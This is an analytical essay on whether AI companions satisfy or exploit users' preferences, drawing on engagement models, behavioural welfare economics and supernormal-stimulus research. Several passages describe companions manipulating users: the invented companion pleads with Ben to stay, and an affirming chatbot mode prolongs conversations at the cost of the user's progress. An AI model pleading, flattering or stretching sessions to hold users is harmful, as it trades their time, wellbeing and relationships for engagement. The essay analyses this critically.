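# Telling a satisfied preference from an exploited one in AI companionship

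## AI companions and three meanings of preference

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for an ongoing, emotionally meaningful relationship, whether as a friend, romantic partner, confidant or character in a long-running story. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this, while others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people use in the same way. People spend hours with these systems, pay for them and say they like them, but none of this shows whether a companion meets an emotional need or only triggers the responses that normally serve that need. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have concepts that might distinguish the two, but these sometimes conflict.

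Researchers define "AI companion" differently. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reserves the term for systems designed for companionship. Eom and Renner (2026), who interviewed 20 users for *Interpersonalized Affordances*, include any sustained and emotionally significant engagement with a conversational agent, whatever the product. The wider definition is more useful here because much AI companionship takes place outside the dedicated apps.

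Two US states have also put the term into law, and *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares their tests. New York's test is based on conduct and covers systems that keep information from one session to the next, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. California's covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". That wording presupposes that a chatbot can meet such needs, which is the point in dispute.

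### Who uses them

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that turned a user's sentences back into questions, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. Commercial companions came much later. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014, Replika followed in 2017, and Character.AI opened to the public in 2022.

Companies' user counts are a poor guide to how many people use AI companions now. Xiaoice's operator claims about 660 million users, but Rijo notes that no auditor has checked this figure. For Replika, De Freitas gives 2.5 million users, while *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 30 million by August 2024. The larger number probably includes everyone who ever registered.

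Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,026 UK adults before enrolling them in a four-week trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The 68% must be a share of the people who used AI for these purposes, since only a third of the whole sample did.

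Use among American teenagers looks heavier. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 of them by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. About 18% practised social interactions with a companion, and a third had taken an important or serious conversation to one instead of a person.

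Studies of users and their posts fit the British finding about general assistants. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with the system, and interviewed 30 people. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, which has more than 27,000 members, and found that companionship often began by accident, in the course of practical use. Popular posts from such a forum are a poor sample of users, but they show that a person can end up with a companion without choosing one, which matters for any account that starts from what people choose.

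Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They call an AI relationship-seeking if it shows personality and feeling, reveals things about itself and signals that it is invested in the user.

### The main services in December 2026

*An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced on 12 October that Character.AI, for years the best-known dedicated AI companion service in the West, had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US firm keep operating under court supervision. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that these included lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.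 The company had restricted open-ended chat for under-18s from October 2025 and later ended their access to it.

On 2 December Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer of its platform. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the firm bid more than $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both deals still need court approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. Adult users' chat histories would pass to the platform's buyer. Bradbury (2026), in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*, reports that 42 attorneys general objected to an earlier version of the sale, which covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company replies that it is selling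 a service, not a store of data, that the histories transfer so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the deal excludes under-18 accounts.

Replika is still on sale. The listing *Replika AI Companion* gives a free tier and yearly plans at $79.99 and $89.99, prices its publisher last checked on 3 December. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027 for companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interaction.

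### How companies tune companions and earn money from them

Every current companion runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. A dedicated app adds a description of the character, stored facts about the user, and human-like cues. Court documents cited by Rijo list some of Character.AI's cues: typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a message. These cues don't improve the content of a reply.

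Developers then tune the model on people's reactions. In the usual method, human raters compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict these marks, then adjust the original model so that its replies score higher. A rater typically sees a short exchange. Kirk and colleagues point out that training rewards approval in brief, isolated interactions, whereas people use the finished system for months. A reply that a rater likes may not serve someone who reads similar replies every night.

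A company that runs a companion also has engagement data: how long people talk, whether they return the next day, and whether they renew. It can show two versions of a character to two groups of users and keep the one that retains people longer. De Freitas argues that consumer companion apps "typically monetize engagement" and so have an incentive to add features that make leaving harder. But this incentive doesn't establish what any one company did, and how companion apps earn money complicates the incentive itself.

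PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts mobile revenue from companion apps as a whole at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. Most users pay nothing. Rijo cites an estimate from the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% subscribe, so advertising has to make up some of the missing revenue.

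Character.AI's bankruptcy papers describe one such business in unusual detail. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, summarises a sworn declaration by the chief executive. The service had about 12 million monthly users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million, $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertisements, and it was losing $8–9 million a month. PYMNTS adds that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, or about $7 million a month, which is more than its total revenue in August.

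Taken at face value, these figures mean that the average user spent about 60 hours a month on the service and brought in about 44 cents. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for two hours, and each extra message adds to the company's computing costs, so a subscription business gains more from renewals than from long sessions. With advertising, longer sessions leave room for more ads. A company that earns money from both has reason to want users to be attached to the service and, up to a point, to spend more time on it.

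### Three meanings of preference

"Want" has at least three meanings, and whether people who spend two hours a day with an AI companion want to do so depends on which meaning we use.

A nurse sets her alarm for six so that she can run before work, but four mornings out of five she switches it off and sleeps. Her revealed preference, which is what others infer she wants from what she does, is for sleep. At a party she says that she wants to run every morning, which is her stated preference. She later spends a quiet afternoon of her holiday thinking it over, using notes on how she felt after each run and lie-in. She decides that the daily plan was mostly a wish to keep up with a colleague and that two runs a week would be good for her. This is reflective endorsement, a person's approval of their own desire or use after informed and calm consideration, and it differs from both her revealed and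 her stated preference.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea of revealed preference in 1938. If a person takes one option when another was available and affordable, the choice reveals that they prefer the first. This inference is attractive largely because it requires no access to anyone's mind, but it applies only to the options that were open. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees described waking at night, unsure whether the trouble was asthma or anxiety, at an hour when they couldn't call a friend or a therapist. A log of that night is evidence that the interviewee preferred the companion to lying awake alone, but not that they preferred it to a friend.

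Different measures of behaviour can also conflict. Character.AI's users spent a lot of time on the service but very little money. Averages can mislead too. Liu (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recalls that an earlier chief executive had claimed more than 20 million monthly users, averaging 75 minutes a day. The later figures, 12 million users at 120 minutes, might mean that the service had become more absorbing or, equally, that casual users had left. Researchers have built a formal model of when engagement tracks what users want.

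Stated preferences have a different kind of weakness, because the answer depends on the question. A thumbs-up rates a single reply and doesn't show what the user thinks of the whole hour of conversation, or of the six months of use around it. Reflective endorsement is meant to cover these longer periods, but logs and ratings don't capture it. Someone has to give the user the relevant facts and enough time and calm to weigh them, and then ask.

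### Satisfied and exploited preferences

A satisfied preference is one that, when fulfilled, gives the person what the preference is for. An exploited preference is a pull that a product uses to obtain a person's time, money or data without giving them what the pull is for. The evidence and hard cases that follow will test these provisional definitions.

Charging users is not enough to make an AI companion exploitative. If it delivers what they came for, it has satisfied a preference for a fee, as a restaurant does. A companion can also disappoint users without exploiting them, for example if it is free, helps nobody and collects nothing from them.

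The difficulty is in the phrase "what the preference is for", which both definitions use. Thirst is for water, and anyone can check whether a drink contains any. It is much less clear what a wish for a companion's company is for. Eom and Renner's interviewees spoke of calming down, saying things without fear of judgement and feeling heard. A well-phrased reply may fully satisfy a man who wants to be calm enough to sleep. But if he wants somebody to care whether he sleeps, the same reply may give him only the signs of care, and he may be unable to say which he wanted.

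### Ana and Ben

Two invented users, Ana and Ben, will make the problem concrete. Their stories are not evidence, but with them we can hold some facts fixed while we vary others.

Two users each talk to the same companion for an hour a night, pay for a subscription, and give the companion high ratings. Their logs are identical, so an analyst at the company could not tell them apart.

Ana uses the hour to rehearse conversations she finds hard, such as asking her sister for an apology or inviting a colleague to lunch. She then has many of those conversations, and she sees more of her friends than before. Ben means to stop after twenty minutes, but when he says goodnight the companion pleads with him to stay, and he does. He sees fewer of his friends than he used to. Suppose also that the companion caused the change in each case, though this would be hard to establish with real people.

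Neither revealed preference nor the ratings can distinguish Ana's case from Ben's. The working definitions seem to, because Ana gets what she came for, while Ben spends forty minutes a night more than he intended, about twenty hours a month, and ends up with less company. But when asked after six months whether he would choose the companion again, knowing how it has gone, Ben says he would. Anyone who calls his preference exploited has to explain why his own verdict does not settle the matter, but accepting that verdict still leaves the question of what to make of his intention each evening to stop after twenty minutes.

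## Why time spent does not show what users want

If Ben opens his companion every night and stays for an hour, the simplest explanation is that he wants to. The argument from revealed preference makes this explanation into a defence of the product:

1. People who are free to choose pick what they want most from the options open to them.
2. Users of a companion are free to stop at any moment, yet they carry on, and they come back.
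3. So they want the companion more than anything else they could be doing.
4. Getting what they want most serves people.
5. So the companion serves its users.

In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018), Lyngs, Binns and colleagues have an invented technology executive make this argument to defend an app that feeds people cat videos. The executive says, "If they keep watching them, that means our algorithms got it right." When a colleague objects that people sometimes end up doing things they don't really want to do, because their impulses usually win, the executive asks what entitles anyone else to decide which desire should prevail. The argument's strength is that anyone who rejects it seems to need some other authority on what users want, and the obvious candidates are experts and companies.

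The argument fails at premise 1, though premise 4 is also open to dispute, since people can want something because of a false belief about it. A smoker who is trying to quit but lights another cigarette has chosen to smoke. As Lyngs and colleagues point out, an algorithm that treats human choices as optimal apart from random noise may conclude that his true preference is to smoke. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the milder example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might infer that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. So premise 1 holds only for some acts, and counting the acts doesn't show which ones.

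### A model of a divided user

Kleinberg and colleagues modelled this idea mathematically. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but we can apply the model to a companion by treating each exchange of messages as one item, or step. The company in the model is trying to make its users happy, not to extract money from them, so any failure comes from how it interprets their behaviour.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. One of them, system 2, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. While its interest lasts, each item is worth v to it on average. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth W, so the net gain per item is v − W. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q, which they call the span of the content. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it.

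System 1 reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 decides whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. The probability p is called moreishness, after the word "moreish" for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session therefore has two phases. During the first, system 2 still wants to be there. Since it has a 1 − q chance of being done after each item, this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each item appeals to system 1. The chance of at least one extra item is p, of at least two p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1−p) extra items. Each of these costs the user W and brings nothing in return. Writing T for the length of the session and S for its net utility as system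 2 judges it, the expected values are:

E[T] = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

E[S] = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the second expression comes out negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both values are zero.

Take W = 1 and v = 2.2, and compare two companions, A and B.

| Companion | q | p | Wanted steps | Unwanted steps | Session length | Net utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
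| B | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| B, made more moreish | 0.8 | 6/7 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

A's user gains 1.2 on each of ten steps. B's user gains 1.2 on each of five steps and then loses 1 on each of the next five, for a net gain of 1. Raising B's moreishness, p, from 5/6 to 6/7 lengthens the session and reduces that net gain to zero. If p goes any higher, the user loses more than they gain from a visit and quits altogether. A company that kept raising p would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when p is the only thing a company can vary, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

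A weaker form of the argument from revealed preference survives in this model. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back can't be worse off, on average, than if they stayed away. Returning each night is therefore better evidence of what a user wants than the hour they then spend in the app. But it shows only that net utility isn't negative, which is true of both A's 12 and B's 1. That condition can still be hard to meet. If Ben wants twenty minutes and stays for sixty, those twenty must be worth at least three times as much to him as twenty minutes of what he would otherwise be doing.

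### What a company can learn from engagement

The well-meaning company observes only T, not S. If it runs A and B side by side, it finds that sessions last ten steps in both groups and concludes that A and B are equally good. If it then tests the more moreish version of B, it sees a 10% improvement and adopts that version, which is worth nothing to its users.

A's session lengths vary more than B's, but looking at variation as well as the average doesn't help in general, because p and q affect session length in exactly the same way. If B's values are swapped, so that q is 5/6 and p is 0.8, the whole distribution of session lengths stays the same, while net utility rises from 1 to 3.2.

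Keeping p as low as possible is not a safe choice for the company either, because what makes a reply hard to leave may also make it better. Suppose that v rises by 0.8 times p, with q still at 0.8. At p = 0 the session lasts 5 steps and is worth 6. At p = 0.5 it lasts 6 steps and is worth 7, so the user is better off with a companion that is harder to leave. Beyond that point sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at about 14.6 steps. The company cannot tell from engagement data where utility starts to fall.

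Engagement can be misleading even when system 1 is not involved. Suppose the company changes A so that it takes longer to get to the point, which raises q to 0.95 and lowers v to 1.4. Sessions double to 20 steps, but net utility falls from 12 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. They prove that, in their model, when the version with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, it is either more moreish than the best version or has a longer span and a lower value per item. A companion that takes an hour to calm someone it could have calmed in ten minutes would be an example of the second case, and its user might never feel pulled to stay against their will.

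The number of people who use a product is a better indicator of what users want than the length of their sessions. As a product becomes harder to stop using, people with better alternatives leave first, so longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign. Character.AI's shift towards fewer users and longer daily use fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because the company also barred under-18s during that period and may have changed how it counted. Surveys of users, and tools that let them limit their own use, could provide more of the missing data.

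### How well the assumptions fit a companion

The model treats items as independent draws from one unchanging pool. This is reasonable for a feed, but each part of a conversation depends on what came before, and someone may need half an hour of small talk before they can say what is troubling them. The later parts of such a session would be worth more than the earlier ones, and cutting it short would do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider sessions in which the value of each item shrinks steadily, and find that users behave in much the same way, but they don't cover sessions that improve.

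A companion may also be less moreish than a video feed. In an extension of the model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts system 1, while autoplay does not. A companion's user usually has to make a small decision about what to write before each reply. How much this interrupts system 1 probably depends on the companion's last message, because answering a direct question takes less thought than finding a new subject.

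The most important assumption protecting users is that system 2 correctly forecasts what a visit is worth on average, even if it doesn't know p or q. Suppose B's moreishness is 10/11, so that ten unwanted steps follow the five wanted ones, and a visit is worth −4. A user who believes it is 5/6 expects to gain 1, so they open the app every night and lose each time. Coming back no longer shows that the visits are worth making, so even the weaker argument fails for this user. Someone who plans every evening to stop early but never does may be making this mistake, although people can also set themselves limits that they know they will break.

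Kleinberg and colleagues also hold the user's tastes fixed and leave habit formation for later work. The model holds W fixed as well. But if long evenings with an AI companion weaken a user's friendships, the alternative to the companion gets worse, so W falls, and a product that was not worth using can become worth using. With W at 0.8 instead of 1, the version of B that was worth nothing gives a net utility of 2.2. It would then be rational for the user to return, partly because the companion had weakened those friendships.

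### Is there a true preference to recover?

These calculations count only what system 2, the long-run self, gains. Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. But it isn't obvious why a person's plan for the evening should count for more than their enjoyment of it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a broader practice of this kind, which they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. When someone's choices conflict, many behavioural economists treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody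 has given a psychological account of that agent.

In their main example, a man called Joe goes to a cafeteria and chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, memory, intelligence and self-control. If his reasons don't settle whether cake or fruit is better, he can let the display sway him as Joe does without making an error in reasoning. In that case Joe has no hidden preference for an economist to find. They argue that equating the inner agent with a reflective "System 2" doesn't solve this problem, because reflective thought evolved later than automatic thought and may mainly support it. We have no reason to assume that reflective thought has its own complete set of preferences.

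Many evenings with a companion may be like Joe's lunch. Someone who opens the app with no plan, and talks for ten minutes when the replies are flat and an hour when they are warm, may have no answer to how long she really wanted to talk. The model's q would then not describe anything about her. But Infante and colleagues allow that two-system models are perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. A user who sets a limit and keeps breaking it is closer to that case, because he formed the intention himself and an economist doesn't have to reconstruct it. So the objection narrows the range of users the model fits, but the model still fits people who are in conflict with themselves.

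In behavioural welfare economics, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) had already tried to do without hidden preferences in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which defines welfare by choices alone. They separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses, such as the time of day or the order of a list. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. Where choices conflict, the options have no ranking.

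Suppose a user decides each morning to talk for twenty minutes that night, but chooses to talk for an hour once the conversation is under way. By this standard, neither choice is better. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict. Some people would trust the choice made in advance, because it is free of lapses of self-control, and others would trust the choice made in the moment, because a person properly appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone "cannot resolve that controversy". Asking the user which choice should count doesn't resolve it either, since a user who answers in the morning is again choosing in advance.

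They do allow economists to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misread the situation. Their examples include American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, and addicts in whom drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. This might apply to a user who stays because he believes the character will suffer if he leaves, but it would not apply to one who understands what he is talking to and stays because the conversation is pleasant. Infante and colleagues regard setting choices aside in this way as similar to purification, but it requires evidence of a particular error rather than a complete set of hidden preferences.

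Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers the criticisms that Robert Sugden, one of the three objectors, made in a 2018 book. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands those criticisms if economists rethink its normative foundations. Sugden (2021) still maintains that most normative behavioural economics relies on an inner rational agent. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together), which requires no such agent.

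Neither side's position supports the argument from revealed preference. If Joe has no settled preference between cake and fruit, his taking the cake doesn't reveal one, and the same goes for an unplanned hour with a companion. Sugden proposes that economists value people's opportunities to choose without claiming to know the preferences behind their choices. His proposal supports leaving users free to talk to companions, but it isn't evidence that the companions do them good.

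### When users try to steer the companion

Users can also try to change what a product gives them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who do this against their own impulses. System 2 again decides whether to engage, and system 1 decides for how long. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning company, the algorithm is designed to maximise engagement or another measure, such as users' approval. It learns what kind of user someone is from what they accept and refuse.

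One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which prolongs conversations by validating the user's feelings, even if this delays progress. Some users want affirmation. But suppose another user, Carla, would get 8 units of benefit from each affirming conversation and 10 from each challenging one, and affirming conversations last twice as long. If she accepts both, an algorithm that maximizes engagement will affirm her. To make affirmation the less engaging option, she has to refuse it more than half the time, and each time she refuses, she misses a conversation she would have found worthwhile.

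In the hardest case, so many other users favour affirmation that the algorithm offers it by default. Carla can accept affirmation every time for a reward of 8, or refuse it once, get nothing that time, and receive 10 from then on. Shirali shows that refusing is better for her only if her horizon, the number of future conversations that effectively count in her decision, exceeds the better reward divided by the difference between the two rewards. For Carla, that threshold is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 conversations. If affirmation were worth 9 to her, the threshold would be 10, so she needs more patience when the better mode has a smaller advantage. A user with a shorter horizon accepts affirmation every time, and the algorithm gives her more of it.

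A button for signalling disinterest makes this easier if pressing it takes a little effort, so that people who like affirmation don't bother. If pressing it takes Carla 1 unit of effort, the horizon she needs falls from 5 conversations to 3.5, because she can show what she wants while giving up fewer conversations.

These results come from an idealised game, and Shirali offers no data on real chatbots. But the game adds another reason to distrust engagement as evidence of what users want, because its users choose partly to influence what the algorithm offers them later. Carla may refuse a conversation she would have enjoyed, and a less patient user may accept one she ranks second. Shirali also assumes that users know what each option is worth to them. A user who has only met the affirming mode may not know that a challenging one would help her more, and then she has no reason to refuse anything.

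## Supernormal stimuli: when a cue outruns what it signals

Ethology, the biological study of behaviour, offers one explanation of how a product can hold people's attention without doing them much good. Animals often respond to a simple cue that has usually come with something they need. An exaggerated version of the cue, called a supernormal stimulus, can draw a stronger response than the natural one, even when the thing they need is missing. Some writers think AI companions are supernormal stimuli for friendship and love. If so, the length of Ben's evenings may reflect the strength of the cues rather than how much he benefits.

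### The gull experiments

A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In the 1940s, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues tested which features of the bill trigger the pecking by showing newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counting the pecks. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes the results that Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950. The chicks pecked most at a model that barely resembled a gull, a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its tip.

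The data that Tinbergen published in 1948 showed that the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although accounts of this work often say they preferred red. He later attributed this result to having shown them the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. Machteld (2013), a former student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, reports that ten Cate found discrepancies between Tinbergen's data sheets and his publications.

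In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues then ran the experiment in two ways, using replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, the chicks lost interest in it and it did not come first. When they showed all the models equally often, the red-patched model came first. Tinbergen had described this second experiment in later publications but never carried it out. His correction was nonetheless roughly right.

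This affects the story about the patch, not the one about the rod. But Tinbergen and Perdeck had not tested the rod's effect statistically, so Ross-Smith tried it on lesser black-backed gulls, a closely related species. In one experiment, 31 chicks hatched in an incubator pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, and at a flat cardboard gull's head 17.1 times. The averages were 20.9 and 10.4 in another experiment, with 22 chicks, and 22.0 and 20.1 in a third, which are too close to count as a difference. Ross-Smith suggests that the other models in the third experiment, most of which shared several features with the rod, had made the chicks peck more at everything. So the effect is real, but its size depends on what else the chicks have seen. The experiments also compared the rod only with a cardboard head, not with a living parent with food.

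Exaggerating a cue further did not always strengthen the response. Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks rods of seven widths, from 1 mm to 12 mm. Pecking peaked at 3 to 4.5 mm and declined at greater widths.

### Why exaggeration works

Animals respond to something new according to how it resembles things they or their ancestors have met before, which psychologists call generalisation. If a rat gets food for pressing a lever during a 1,000 Hz tone but not during a 950 Hz tone, it may then press most at a tone somewhat above 1,000 Hz, which has never brought it food. In this effect, called peak shift, the strongest response moves past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* uses the same idea to explain why a cartoon of Richard Nixon can seem to have more "Nixon-ness" than Nixon.

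In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist give a simple model of how this could happen. They represent each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor in a sense organ, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the overlap between two stimuli, we multiply their activations receptor by receptor and add up the results. If s⁺ is a stimulus that the animal responds to strongly and s⁻ is one that it mostly ignores, the response to any stimulus s increases with

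d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

where the dots stand for overlaps. The value of d ranks stimuli by the response they draw, but doesn't give the number of pecks.

An imaginary chick has two receptors and has learned to peck at its parent's bill but not at a twig. The exaggerated bill in the table differs from the twig in the same way as the real bill does, but twice as much.

| Stimulus | Receptor 1 | Receptor 2 | Overlap with bill | Overlap with twig | d |
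| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twig | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Real bill | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Exaggerated bill | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The exaggerated bill activates the first receptor more strongly than the real bill does, so it overlaps with the real bill more than the real bill overlaps with itself. The chick therefore pecks most at the exaggerated bill, although it has never received food from that bill.

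Natural selection can have the same effect as learning, as Staddon (1975) argued early on in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*. If undersized eggs rarely hatch and no bird ever lays a giant one, selection works against a preference for small eggs but not against a preference for giant ones. This may be why an oystercatcher will ignore its own eggs and try to sit on a huge plaster one.

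Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans in *A century of generalization* and concluded that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle. They also found that the response often keeps rising as a stimulus becomes more intense, as when a sound gets louder. When the stimulus changes in kind but not in amount, as when a light changes colour, the response often peaks close to what the animal already knows. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) likewise describes the preference that peak shift produces as "directional, but limited".

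### Stronger, mistaken and harmful responses

A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than the natural cue. An animal that responds this way isn't necessarily making a mistake, and even if it is, the mistake may not harm it.

The gull chicks pecked harder at the rod and got no food for it, but they weren't harmed, because the trials lasted only 30 seconds and a newly hatched chick carries about four days' worth of yolk. It also isn't clear what mistake they made, since that depends on what the rod signaled to them. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod looked like a parent's bill seen from below, but when Ross-Smith tested a model of the underside of the head, it did no better than the ordinary model. Ross-Smith also cites an earlier study in which chicks called to model heads but were nearly silent while they pecked at rods. The researchers concluded that the chicks took the rods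 for food, perhaps something like a worm, not for a parent.

Males of the Australian beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* make a more obvious mistake. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that the males were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and had small bumps in the glass, much like a female's wing cases. A male on a bottle loses time he could spend looking for a mate. But nobody made the bottle to attract beetles, and the brewery gains nothing when it does.

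A cuckoo chick does gain from the response it draws. It grows up in the nest of another species, such as a reed warbler, and its begging calls sound like those of a whole brood. The warblers feed a chick that is not theirs, at the expense of their own reproduction. Selection has shaped the calls to get this food, though the chick need not intend anything.

Biologists call a signal a "sensory trap" when it attracts an animal by imitating a cue from another part of its life, such as feeding. These traps do not always harm the animal. Male bowerbirds build structures to attract mates and often decorate them in the colours of the birds' usual food. A female who approaches because of the colour finds no meal, but Ross-Smith notes that she may be able to judge from the quality of the bower whether the male has good genes for her young.

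In *Why we need ecology and evolution for a better understanding of misdirected behaviour*, Mensah, Freitas and colleagues argue that biologists should treat an apparent mistake as neutral until they have measured its effect on survival and reproduction. For example, young prairie voles get practice from the seemingly wasted effort of caring for unrelated pups, and their own pups later grow faster as a result. Ana's rehearsals with her companion may also be useful practice.

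In 2002, the ecologist Martin Schlaepfer and his colleagues proposed the term "evolutionary trap" for responses that do harm. An animal is in an evolutionary trap when it relies on a cue that used to lead to good outcomes, a sudden change, typically caused by humans, has broken that connection, and the animal now chooses a worse option although a better one is available. Newly hatched sea turtles are an example, which Mensah and colleagues also discuss. Hatchlings crawl towards the brightest horizon, which at night used to be the sea. Artificial lights now lead them the wrong way, although the sea is still there as the better option.

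### The case that AI companions are supernormal

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett extended the idea to people in a 2010 book, and in *The Scientist* she linked supernormal stimuli to modern wars and health problems. Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, applies the idea to AI companions, which offer endless patience, perfect attentiveness and unconditional approval, without the friction of a human relationship. He adds that, unlike a plaster egg, they can adapt to each user. Mishra argues by analogy and doesn't measure anyone's response to a companion.

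De Freitas makes a more detailed case, starting from attachment theory, which holds that people in distress have an innate tendency to seek out a protective or reliable figure. He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other attachment figures have only in part. His comparison covers seven features: responding to the person, seeming to empathise, being available on demand, seeming to have an inner life, validating feelings, not judging, and eliciting care.

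Celebrities have only one of the seven, an apparent inner life. Pets don't empathise or validate, and people are not always available and often judge. AI companions have all seven, at least to some degree. Because they elicit care, the last of the seven, users may feel responsible for the companion as well as comforted by it.

De Freitas also argues that users show all four of the usual markers of attachment:

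- *Proximity maintenance* is the wish to stay close. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it every night before bed.
- *Separation distress* is sadness or longing when access to the attachment figure ends.
- *Safe haven* means that a person turns to the figure for comfort, as many users do when they are upset.
- *Secure base* means that the relationship gives a person enough confidence to explore and to manage on their own. De Freitas considers the evidence for this the weakest of the four. It includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not.

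The best evidence of separation distress comes from two software updates that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app in 2023, and OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5 in 2025. Users complained on Reddit about both changes, but Replika's users showed more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and a greater sense that the companion they knew was gone. For both products, users who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

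The researchers then asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and compared their answers with how they would feel about losing a pet or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. The users didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by the other losses, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else on the list except a pet.

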